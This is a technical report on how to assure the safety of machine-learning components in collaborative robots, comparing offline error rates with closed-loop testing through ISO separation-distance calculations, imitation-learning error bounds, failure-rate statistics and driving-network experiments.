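# Closed-loop and offline safety assurance of machine learning in collaborative robots

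## Collaborative robots, learned components and the two ways of testing them

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that repeats a programmed task, such as welding a seam or moving parts from one tray to another. For a long time, fences separated these arms from people on the factory floor. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out that this made the safety argument easy, because engineers had to show that the isolation worked and could mostly ignore the robot's own technology.

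That argument no longer holds once the fence is removed. In a collaborative application, a person and a moving robot share a workspace for at least part of the task. The term comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) reissued the standard's second part, which covers complete installations, in February 2025. The new edition drops the older phrase "collaborative robot". *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter and explains that collaboration is a property of the whole application, including the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machines, and not of the arm alone. For example, the same arm is more dangerous when it carries a blade than when it carries foam. The standard covers only industrial work. It excludes medical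 robots, service robots that the public can reach, and the hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

Some of these installations contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Examples include a neural network that finds the operator's hands in a camera image and a model that predicts where the operator will step next. Nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters which hands it will miss, so developers have to test it. They can do this in two different ways, and researchers disagree about how much either can show about the safety of the person next to the arm.

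### The conveyor cell

*Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of a simple cell in which a conveyor belt brings objects to a robot arm and a human operator, who sort them together. In the physical demonstrator, ARENA, the learned component classifies the objects and keeps learning from the operator's gestures during the work. In the simulated version, a neural network detects the operator's hands, and its output feeds into the robot's braking. The simulated version poses the harder safety problem because a mistake by the network can leave the arm moving when it should stop.

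In simplified form, one turn of the loop in that cell begins when the camera takes an image of the belt, the arm and the operator. The network turns the image into a list of hand positions, which may be empty. The controller uses the list to decide whether the arm keeps its speed or brakes, and the arm carries out the decision for a fraction of a second. The operator sees the arm move or halt, and reaches further, pulls back or waits. The camera then takes its next image, which depends on all of the previous steps.

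This dependence can make errors worse. Suppose the network misses a hand because the glove is the same colour as the belt. The list is empty, so the arm keeps its speed and swings forward, covering part of the hand. The next image shows less of the hand, which makes a second miss more likely. Alternatively, the operator may notice the arm coming and snatch the hand back into plain view. If the network instead mistakes a carton for a hand, the arm halts, an object goes past unsorted, and the operator may lean across the belt to grab it, coming closer to the robot than if the output had been correct. These sequences are invented, and how often anything like them happens in a real cell is an empirical question. All of them are possible, but none can occur when the network is run on a folder of stored images.

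### Offline and closed-loop testing

Offline testing means running a learned component on inputs that the tester fixed in advance and scoring its outputs, which do not affect later inputs. For the hand detector, the tester might collect thousands of labelled photographs and count the hands that the network finds. Because the inputs are fixed, the test is cheap to run and exactly repeatable. The tester can compare two networks on identical images and can fill the set with rare conditions, such as low sun through a window, that might take months to occur on the factory floor.

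Closed-loop testing runs the component inside a real or simulated robot system, so that its outputs change what the camera records next. Unlike offline testing, it is naturally scored by how close the arm came to the person, how fast it was moving at the time, and whether they touched. The distinction does not depend on how realistic the images are, so a test on photographs from a working factory is still offline, while a test in a simulated cell with a simulated operator is closed-loop.

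A laboratory set-up from Prague was tested in both ways. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, combined a KUKA arm with a depth camera and OpenPose, a neural network that locates points on the human body such as the nose and the wrists. They discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.6, a threshold they found by running the network on a scene with no human in it. This offline test is a sensible way to suppress false alarms, but it does not measure how many detections of real wrists the threshold discards. Later they ran a closed-loop test of the whole system, in which an operator reached in to replace objects. They timed the robot's task over 20 repetitions, which measured productivity rather than safety.

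So a test that puts a component in the loop is not necessarily a safety test. *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol from COVR, a project on validating collaborative applications, comes much closer to being one. A high-speed camera films the robot and operator in a systematic selection of potentially hazardous situations, and the tester checks whether the control system prevents a collision in each. The protocol's main weakness is that the selection leaves out any dangerous situation nobody thought of.

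### Where the learning sits

How much this matters to the operator depends on what the learned component does. A safety function is one whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close. The hand detector in the simulated conveyor cell is part of such a function. So are the networks in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, which locate people in the shared workspace so that the robot can move as fast as is allowed at that distance. If such a network fails to detect someone, the arm moves too fast near them.

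*Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (2021) describes a different division of labour in the conveyor cell. The learned classifier is part of task control and identifies each object, which determines where the arm takes it. A separate function monitors the distance between robot and operator. If a wrong classification sends the arm to the wrong place, the monitoring function should still stop it in time. The safety claim therefore rests mainly on that function. The classifier's error rate affects safety only indirectly, because an operator who keeps having to correct the sorting will reach into the cell more often.

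The ARENA demonstrator adds another difficulty because its learned component keeps changing during the work. A result from either kind of test describes the network only as it was on the day of the test. Eder and colleagues saw this problem in the draft of ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification on collaborative robots. The draft assumed that hardware, software, workplace and task would all be available in finished form for risk assessment before anybody switched the system on, which they considered at odds with an operator teaching the robot new tasks "on the fly". Even for finished systems, the step from risk assessment to safeguards is weak in practice. Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre reviewed the literature in *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* and found it often unclear how designers make this step.

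The word "online" causes confusion because authors use it for three different things. Many write "online testing" for what this report calls closed-loop testing. Adigun and colleagues use "online" in that sense and also for learning that continues during operation. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* uses "checked online" to mean that the system measures the distance to the operator while the robot works. A system can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a network that has finished training can go through closed-loop tests, a network that keeps learning during operation may have passed only an offline test, and a laser scanner with no learned components can check distances at run time.

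### Keeping apart and limiting contact

ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, lists four methods of collaborative operation. Two of them are a monitored standstill and guiding the arm by hand. The arm carries out its own task next to a person only in the other two, and most of the debate about learned components concerns these two methods. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates most of the specification and describes these two methods in more detail.

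Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from the person, or slow enough, that it can stop before contact. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes it as a function that external observer systems provide, so its quality depends on sensors outside the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a common form in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when a person is inside the protective field and runs at full speed when the warning field is clear. In between, its speed rises linearly with the person's distance. For example, if the boundaries were at 1.2 m and 2.0 m, the robot would run at half speed with a person at 1.6 m.

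Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps force and pressure below limits that depend on the part of the body. The specification and the new standard give values for 29 body regions, and they separate two kinds of contact: clamping, where the body part cannot escape, and a brief impact from which it can recoil. From such a limit an engineer can calculate a speed. Svarny and colleagues did it for a blow to the chest. They took half the mass of their 23.9 kg robot as the moving mass, about 12 kg, and 40 kg for the person, which gives a combined effective mass μ of 9.2 kg. With a contact area A of 1 cm², a pressure limit p of 2.4 million pascals and a body stiffness K of 25,000 newtons per metre, the highest permitted relative speed is

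$$v = \frac{p \cdot A}{\sqrt{\mu K}} = \frac{240}{\sqrt{9.2 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.50 \text{ m/s}$$

They then ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to leave a margin. The result does not apply to the head, where they read the specification as permitting no contact with a moving robot. This exception matters for learned components because a system can treat heads and hands differently only if some part of it can distinguish them.

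### The protective separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring everything hangs on one number. The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. Svarny and colleagues reproduce the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas for this distance are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, a binding part of the standard. For example, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default, while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 s.

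| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | distance the robot covers before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | distance the robot covers while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| C | how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.20 |
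| Z_d + Z_r | uncertainty in the positions of person and robot | assumed | 0.10 |
| S_p | protective separation distance | sum | 1.19 |

Halving the speed in the braking term, S_s, is correct if the deceleration is constant, here 3.3 m/s², because the average speed during braking is then half the initial speed. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) has the equivalent expression, speed squared over twice the deceleration. But Svarny and colleagues, who also halve the speed, call this a slight alteration of the specification's very conservative demands. With the full speed, S_s doubles to 0.30 m and the total rises to 1.34 m. An engineer who has not measured how the arm brakes has no good reason to use the shorter distance.

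Published figures vary for similar reasons. Svarny and colleagues calculate 1.17 m, almost the same as the illustration, but with a slower stop (0.43 s) and no intrusion allowance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m, leaving out the position uncertainties as negligible. That looks optimistic for a camera whose images are processed by a neural network. OpenPose outputs only points, which don't capture the width of a hand. When Svarny and colleagues added allowances for the parts of the two bodies that lie beyond the detected points, their distance grew from 1.17 m to between 1.28 and 1.38 m.

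The distance the person walks is the largest item in the table, and it grows with every delay. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, of which 0.16 m is for the person and 0.10 m for the robot. A hand detector that processes 30 images a second loses that 0.1 s if it misses a hand in three consecutive images, and the required distance rises to 1.45 m. If it keeps missing the hand, no distance is large enough. C and the uncertainty terms allow for late and inaccurate detection, but not for a complete failure to detect. The standard handles the failure of a safety function separately, through required levels of reliability.

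A neural network is used in that position instead of a laser scanner mostly because the scanner's zones slow production so much. An operator who sorts objects at a belt together with an arm is often within 1.19 m of it. A robot that monitors only the distance to its base must also add its own reach, which increased the separation distance in the Prague set-up from 1.17 m to 1.97 m before any allowance for body width. Svarny and colleagues got the shortest task times among their collaborative arrangements by measuring distances between individual parts of the robot and the body, slowing to 0.42 m/s when any part came near, and stopping only for the head. This method depends on a learned component that identifies body parts correctly. They state that their pipeline was not safety-rated, and neither were depth cameras of that kind at the time.

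### The claim, and what a guarantee would be

Adigun and colleagues argue that offline approaches cannot reasonably give strong assurances for systems like the conveyor cell. They say developers must build such assurances around the goals of the collaborative application, and they propose a risk-driven process for doing so. The aim can be called closed-loop assurance, meaning a justified safety claim about the robot, workplace and person together, with evidence on how they interact.

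There is little direct evidence for the negative half of this claim. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* cites only one study for the finding that offline and closed-loop results differ, by Haq and colleagues in 2020, and that study concerns driving. The claim rests mainly on the structure of the loop. When the network's output influences what the operator does next, a fixed set of images cannot contain the operator's response to this particular network's mistakes. In principle, a large enough set, with every arm position and every posture of the hand, would include whatever the loop might produce. But somebody has to assemble that set, and to know how often each image would come up in real work, they would need to know how operators behave around this network and this controller. The claim is qualified by the word "reasonably", so the disagreement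 is largely about how much of the operator's behaviour a tester can anticipate. The claim also applies much more to a hand detector inside the braking function than to an object classifier with an independent scanner beside it.

People who ask for a guarantee of safety may mean a proof under assumptions. The calculation in the table comes close to one. If the person never exceeds 1.6 m/s, the system reacts within 0.1 s and the arm brakes as stated, the arm stops before the person reaches it. An operator who runs at 2.5 m/s breaks the first assumption. In the 0.4 s before the arm stops, the operator and the arm would together cover 1.25 m, more than the 1.19 m available, and they could collide even with perfect sensors.

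Others mean a statistical bound, for example that, with 95% confidence, the detector fails to detect a hand for longer than 0.1 s in fewer than one reach in ten thousand. Such a bound requires no assumption about why the network fails, but the tested reaches must resemble those in daily work.

In industrial safety practice, a guarantee usually means an accepted residual risk, where someone responsible has estimated how likely and how severe the remaining harm is and judged it tolerable. Eder and colleagues similarly describe certification as assurance that a system poses no unacceptable risk. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* uses provable assurance, likelihoods and risk thresholds, which can lead to different conclusions about the same cell. For example, a proof that assumes people move at walking speed remains valid in a factory where they run to catch a falling part, but the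 risk there may still be unacceptable. Since Adigun and colleagues start from risks, an accepted residual risk is probably closest to what they mean by strong assurance. It is a weaker guarantee than a proof and depends more on judgement, because someone has to decide which risks to count and what evidence about the operator is good enough.

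## What an offline error rate can prove about a robot working with a person

An offline test of a learned component usually produces a single error rate. For example, a hand detector misses 1% of the hands in the test images, or a control policy (a rule that turns each observation into an action) picks a different action from the demonstrator in 1% of the recorded steps. How much this rate can prove about the robot's behaviour next to a person is partly a mathematical question. Most of the theory concerns imitation learning, where a robot learns a control policy from recordings of an expert doing the task. Few of the theorems include a second person in the workspace, but they are still relevant to collaborative robots because the operator is part of what the robot observes and what its actions change.

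### How small errors grow

When a robot imitates an expert, its own actions affect what it observes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that ordinary supervised training ignores this. They derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance, and the bound grows with the square of the task's length.

The argument takes a few lines. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst outcome). An offline tester runs the policy π on recordings of the expert π* and finds that it picks a different action in a fraction ε of the steps. Until its first wrong action, the running robot has been in the same situations as the expert. The tester's figure still applies there, so the chance of a first wrong action somewhere in the T steps is at most Tε. After that the robot may be in a situation that no recording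 contains. The test gives no information about what it does there, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. With J for the expected total cost,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon \times T = J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If an arm hands over a part in 5 seconds and picks ten actions a second, T is 50. If ε is 1% and mistakes have no after-effects, the arm would make half a mistake per handover on average. The bound allows an extra cost of 25, as if half the handover went as badly as possible.

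That worst case can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem and cites problems in which the cost grows with T². One is a prediction task by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before, so a mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 1%, the formula for this task gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps, nearly 19 times the 0.5 expected from the offline error rate alone.

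Their remedy is a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains a policy on the expert's recordings, runs it, notes the situations it gets into, and asks the expert what they would have done in each. These answers go into the training set, the developer trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The error rate ε now refers to situations that the policy itself produces. Suppose also that a single wrong action costs at most u extra if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then the bound becomes

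$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time and adds up the cost of the T replacements. For u = 2, the upper bound on the extra cost of the handover is 1 instead of 25.

The better bound is less useful for protecting someone standing next to the arm than it seems. It requires closed-loop data, because measuring ε on the policy's own situations means running the policy. And u is small only where the expert can recover from a mistake. The expert can bring an arm that drifts over an empty table back on course in a few steps, but can't undo a blow to the head. If cost means injury, u is largest where the bound matters most. DAgger's first few policies may also make many more mistakes than later ones, which did not matter in the two video games and the character-recognition task that Ross and colleagues used to test it.

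Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a policy trained on recordings alone can also avoid the quadratic growth. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actions. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only linearly with T, provided that the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the expert's own policy is among the candidates. This result concerns how many demonstrations a developer needs and does not change what a tester may conclude from a measured error rate of 1%. Foster and colleagues accept that the older bound is tight for that purpose, even in problems with only three states.

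Their focus on whole sequences suggests that a better measure is the fraction of complete recordings in which the policy deviates at any point. If that fraction is 2%, the extra cost is at most 2% of T, or 1 for the handover, because the tester has measured the chance of a first mistake directly.

### Continuous actions

Counting exact matches makes no sense for joint speeds, because a policy that was always off by 0.001 m/s would count as wrong at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore measure how far the actions differ. They construct control problems in which the error on the expert's recordings is small, but the error of the running policy is larger by a factor of about 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. This is much worse than a quadratic bound. Ignoring constants, at ten steps a second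 the factor is 11 after 5 seconds, 130 after 10 seconds and 17,000 after 20 seconds. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

This is surprising because the systems are stable. Any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the expert controls the system or nobody does. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell the two apart. A robot that did nothing would be stable in both, but it would not be imitating anyone. Any policy that does imitate the expert destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors grow exponentially there.

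The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics and gets no further interaction after the demonstrations. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has no state-dependent randomness. It is an existence result, so it does not show that a typical factory arm behaves this way. An arm's manufacturer knows quite precisely how it responds to a command, and a developer who knows the dynamics could in principle choose only among stable policies. But nobody knows nearly as precisely how the operator responds to the arm.

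Simchowitz and colleagues find that two popular techniques avoid their lower bound. Diffusion policies generate actions from random noise, and action chunking commits the policy to several actions at once. They tried chunks of four and eight actions. At ten steps a second, an arm carrying out an eight-action chunk cannot respond to the operator for 0.8 s, during which the two could close 2.1 m at the speeds used for the protective separation distance (1.6 m/s for the person and 1.0 m/s for the arm). Chunking is therefore acceptable next to a person only if a separate safety function can interrupt the chunk. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) adds that, under deterministic and smooth dynamics, a policy that acts with a delay reduces compounding errors just as much.

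The physical effect of a given error rate depends even on the settings of the arm's motor controller. According to *Tune to Learn* (2026), a stiffer controller turns the same wrong target position into a larger force, and more damping makes the resulting deviation die away faster. Policies with a higher training loss often did better in closed loop, so a developer who compared them by loss alone would often have picked a worse one.

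*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) includes a person in its calculation for household robots that fetch and tidy without being asked. In its model, every error leaves the home less like the training data and raises the robot's error rate by a fixed amount. A robot that starts at 1% and gains one percentage point per error would take on average about 520 steps, or 52 seconds at ten steps a second, to reach a 100% error rate. The model has no recovery, so it is far too pessimistic for a robot at a conveyor belt that carries old mistakes away.

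The paper's other point is harder to dismiss. When a robot takes over one of a person's tasks, the person turns to a different one, and recordings made without the robot do not show how this happens. In the paper's simulation of a household member who adapts to the robot, two earlier methods that had scored above 0.6 out of 1 offline fell below 0.3.

### What an average leaves out

If a hand detector feeds the arm's braking, the danger depends on when the detector makes errors, which an error rate does not measure. This is a simpler problem that does not depend on any theorem about imitation.

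In the worked example, the protective separation distance was 1.19 m, and each extra 0.1 s of delay added 0.26 m. At ten images a second, each missed image adds 0.1 s of delay, so three misses in a row use up 0.78 m and leave 0.41 m. The system still needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake, and in that time the person and the arm would together cover 0.89 m. They therefore meet while the arm is moving at about 0.8 m/s, even if none of the distance allowed for intrusion and position uncertainty is needed for those purposes.

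How often this happens depends on how the misses are spread. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the images that show a hand, each independently of the others. A run of three or more misses begins when the detector gets one image right and then misses three, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01³, or about one in a million. At ten images a second, such a run starts about once in every 28 hours that a hand is in view. Now suppose a second detector also misses 1% of these images, but in bursts of ten. It has one burst in every 1,000 images, or one every 100 seconds, and each burst lasts a full second, long enough for the person and the arm to move 2.6 m closer together. Both detectors have the same offline error rate, but the second produces dangerous runs about a thousand times as often.

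The second case is closer to reality. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a glove because it is the same colour as the belt will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. Adigun and colleagues name illuminance and the colour contrast between operator and background as domain features, meaning measurable properties of the workplace that affect the network. Both usually change slowly. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) says more generally that the errors of learned perception can be heavily biased and depend on the state of the system, unlike the independent sensor noise in control textbooks.

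An offline tester can partly address this by running the detector on video instead of shuffled photographs and reporting the longest run of misses along with the average. But recorded video cannot contain a run of misses caused by the detector under test, as when it misses a hand and the arm in the conveyor cell then covers that hand.

An average also gives every moment the same weight. If hands are close to the arm in 5% of the images and all the misses fall there, an overall miss rate of 1% means a miss rate of 20% near the arm. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, found a similar problem in robot manipulation without people. Across 27 trained policies in simulation, the average error had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the success rate, where −1 would be perfect. When they scored only the critical moments, such as the grasp, and corrected for small differences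 in timing, the correlation improved to −0.87.

So a better choice of what to score recovers much of the missing information, although Huang and colleagues do not claim that it can replace running the robot. Some failures have no counterpart in recordings. In Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), an arm never leaves its rest position, and in the driving tests of *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), errors build up over time.

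### Showing that a failure is rare

Dangerous failures may be so rare that a test contains none of them. Suppose they happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is then e^(−λN). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to push this chance down to 5%:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

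Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours therefore takes about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. One cell running day and night would need 342 years, and a thousand cells would need four months. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent, that the hours resemble normal work and that somebody notices every failure. It also assumes that the system stays the same. A developer who retrains the network has to start counting hours again from zero, unless there is an argument for carrying the old evidence over. A component that keeps learning on the job, like the one in the ARENA demonstrator, never accumulates hours that count. Different gloves or a faster belt can also invalidate the earlier hours, even if the network is unchanged.

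More modest claims are practical to test. A run of 30,000 reaches without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one reach in ten thousand fails. An operator who makes 200 reaches an hour would complete the run in 150 hours. But at that pace, one failure in ten thousand reaches means one every 50 hours, 20,000 times as often as one in a million hours.

A closed-loop trial needs the same three million hours as an offline test, so this arithmetic doesn't favour either method. Offline, those hours would come to 108 billion images. In closed-loop testing, simulated hours count only as far as the simulated operator behaves like a real one. This is a reason not to rely on test counts alone, from either kind of test. For very low failure rates, most of the confidence has to come from knowing how the system works.

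### When a bound on the component is enough

Defenders of component testing can rightly reply that the T²ε bound is so large only because it assumes nothing about what happens after the first mistake. If an engineer knows that every mistake is small and that the controller tolerates mistakes of that size, they can rule out one error setting off a chain of larger ones.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves a theorem of this kind for a controller that relies on a learned perception component. In simplified form, let e be the perception error and d the distance between the system's current state and the nearest training data. Each affects the other:

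$$e \le e_0 + a\,d \qquad\qquad d \le d_0 + b\,e$$

Here e₀ is the error on the training data, a is how fast the error grows away from that data, d₀ is how far the planned movement departs from it, and b is how far a perception error pushes the system off course. Substituting the inequality for d into the one for e gives

$$e \le \frac{e_0 + a\,d_0}{1 - ab} \qquad \text{if } ab < 1$$

With invented values of e₀ = 2 cm, d₀ = 4 cm, a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the error never exceeds 6.7 cm. With the same perception component, the bound rises to 40 cm at b = 1.8, and there is no bound at b = 2.

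Simchowitz and colleagues, who proved the exponential growth, also showed that if the learned policy and the robot together form a stable loop, the error of the running policy is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's recordings. Here ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that survives each step, C is a constant of at least 1 for how much the system amplifies the disturbance at first, and L measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in the state. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 for a task of any length. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) also avoids exponential growth by assuming stable expert trajectories and a smooth policy.

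Suppose the conveyor cell's detector never misses a hand more than three times in a row, in any sequence of images the cell can produce. The engineer increases the separation distance by 0.78 m, to 1.97 m. Under the same assumptions about speeds and braking as before, the arm then stops before contact. This is a valid guarantee for the whole system, and it involves no closed-loop test. Engineers who write such proofs often state the two conditions as a contract between the component and the controller.

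The conditions for the guarantee are hard to establish. A test score describes a sample, but the guarantee requires a limit that holds for every sequence the cell can produce. Those sequences depend on where the arm can be, how far the operator leans over the belt, how much of the hand the arm covers, and what the operator does when the arm fails to slow down, so identifying them requires a model of the closed loop.

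The engineer would still need the model even if the test set included every arm position and hand posture. In some of those combinations the arm hides the hand completely, and no detector using that one camera could then keep to the limit of three. The engineer would have to show that the arm never hides the hand for longer than 0.3 s, which depends on how the arm and the operator move together. A second camera behind the arm might solve the problem, but the engineer would still have to show that the two cameras cover every position that can occur.

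The controller's tolerance also depends on the loop. The 1.97 m figure comes from the speeds of the person and the arm and the time the arm takes to react and brake. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, the physical system limits how small b can be, however good the perception is. The theorem also assumes that the error grows gradually away from the training data, but a hand detector can fail abruptly. If the operator turns a hand sideways, the network may not detect it at all, and an error bound in centimetres no longer applies.

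Getting the component's error bound can also require running the loop. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) proves a bound that holds with high probability, using training data from the running system, and the proof has to allow for inputs that depend on earlier noise. Patel and Chernova state the corresponding condition for the person, which is that the person's goals do not change in response to the robot. Offline evaluation is exact under that condition, but their derivation leaves out drift from the robot's own errors, so a developer would have to rule that out too.

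Offline testing can therefore support a safety guarantee for a robot working next to a person, but an offline error rate is not enough on its own. The guarantee also needs a justified account of which inputs the closed loop can produce and how much error the controller tolerates on them. That account can come from a proof, without a closed-loop test. It is easy to give for an object classifier used alongside an independent laser scanner. It is much harder to give for a hand detector inside the braking function, mainly because it has to include the operator, whose reactions are the least understood part of the loop.

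## Experiments that test the same network offline and in the loop

The theory explains how a small offline error can lead to a large one once the network runs the robot, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers test the same network offline and in the loop and compare the results. Most of these experiments use networks that steer simulated cars, and some use robot arms that handle boxes. Neither kind includes a person working beside the robot, so the results apply only partly to collaborative applications.

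### How often the two tests disagree

Adigun and colleagues support their claim by citing *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), which covered two steering networks. In 2021 Ul Haq and colleagues extended the study to three networks, more than 700 driving scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition held by Udacity, an online education company. Each takes images from a forward-facing camera and outputs a steering angle. For the main comparison, the researchers described a drive using 32 attributes, such as weather, road shape and car speed. They generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, so that every pair of attribute values occurred together at least once.

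They used each scenario twice. In the offline test, the simulator produced a sequence of images labelled with the correct steering angles, and the network predicted an angle for each image without affecting the car. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car along the same road. The offline score was the mean absolute error over the n images,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i|$$

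where θ is the correct angle and θ̂ the predicted one. An average error below 2.5° counted as acceptable. The closed-loop score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane at any time during the drive, and anything below about 1 m counted as safe. Chauffeur's results were as follows.

| Chauffeur, 90 scenarios | Acceptable offline | Unacceptable offline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in closed loop | 18 | 0 |
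| Unsafe in closed loop | 57 | 15 |

The two tests disagreed in 63.3% of the scenarios for Chauffeur, 60.0% for Komanda and 45.5% for Autumn. Almost all the disagreements were scenarios that looked fine offline but ended in a safety violation in the loop. In one of them, the network's steering error was less than 1° in every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane when the network steered.

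Across all three networks, an offline pass was weak evidence that the car would drive safely. The networks passed offline in 194 of the 270 cases, but in 150 of those (77%) the car then strayed too far in the simulator. The violation rate over all 270 cases was 83%, so a pass made a violation only slightly less likely. An offline fail was more informative, since 74 of the 76 fails went with a violation. But the networks drove so badly in the simulator that failing the same numbers of scenarios at random would have been right about 64 times.

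Chauffeur's table has no case that was bad offline but safe in the loop. Autumn and Komanda have one each, both just over the offline limit and just under the closed-loop limit because the road ended before the car could drift farther. Such cases are rare because nothing else in this loop corrects the steering, so a network that is wrong by several degrees for a whole road eventually leaves its lane. They could be more common in a system with a second controller, or with a person who moves out of the way.

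The disagreement rates depend on the limits chosen, and the offline limit looks too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues set it at 2.5°, as the error that would take a car at 30 km/h about 1 m off course in 2.7 s, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. That figure is right if the car travels the 22.5 m in a straight line, but turning the wheels puts a car on a curve. If the angles refer to the front wheels, a car with 2.7 m between its axles and a constant error of 2.5° would be about 4 m off course, and an error of 0.6° would be enough to take it 1 m off. Lowering the limit to 0.6° would not have fixed the offline test, because all three networks would have failed it on Udacity's own test images, where their average errors were between 0.9° and 1.4°. The researchers report that halving their limit changed the counts, but offline testing still gave more optimistic results than testing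 in the loop.

The measure ignores whether an error goes left or right, and changing the limit doesn't fix this. Errors that alternate between left and right mostly cancel out on the road, but errors of the same size that all go left take the car into the oncoming lane.

If developers could tell in advance where the two tests agree, they could skip the closed-loop test there. To find rules for this, the researchers used one algorithm to pick out the attributes most closely linked to agreement and a second to turn them into if-then rules. They then ran further simulations to estimate each rule's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The best rule for predicting agreement was right in only 71% of the scenarios it covered.

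The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed in about 95% of scenarios for Autumn but agreed in slightly more than half for Chauffeur, because Chauffeur steers badly in curves in both tests. Rules found for one version of a network may therefore not hold for the next.

### Scoring the right images

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls tests of the network alone "ineffective in production" for self-driving cars. It cites earlier studies and argues that nobody can trace how small prediction errors add up to a failure. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the original experiment with a changed design and found high agreement between tests of the network alone and tests of the whole system.

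They had three objections to it. The simulated images did not look much like the real ones the researchers had matched them with. The offline labels came from the simulator's autopilot, which uses the exact course of the road and stays in the lane, so they did not cover the images the network receives as the car drifts towards the edge. The error was averaged over the whole drive, so a few seconds of bad steering before a failure barely affected it.

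Stocco and colleagues therefore used a neural network to make the simulated images look real and scored only the images just before each failure. They took the correct angle from the label of the most similar image in the training set. Scored this way, the network's errors built up before most failures. Few failures came without a large prediction error, and large errors rarely occurred otherwise. The result held in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car, which makes this one of the rare comparisons on physical hardware.

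This corrects the original study by showing that, when the car left the road, the networks were making large errors on images that the autopilot's drive did not contain, rather than steering correctly.

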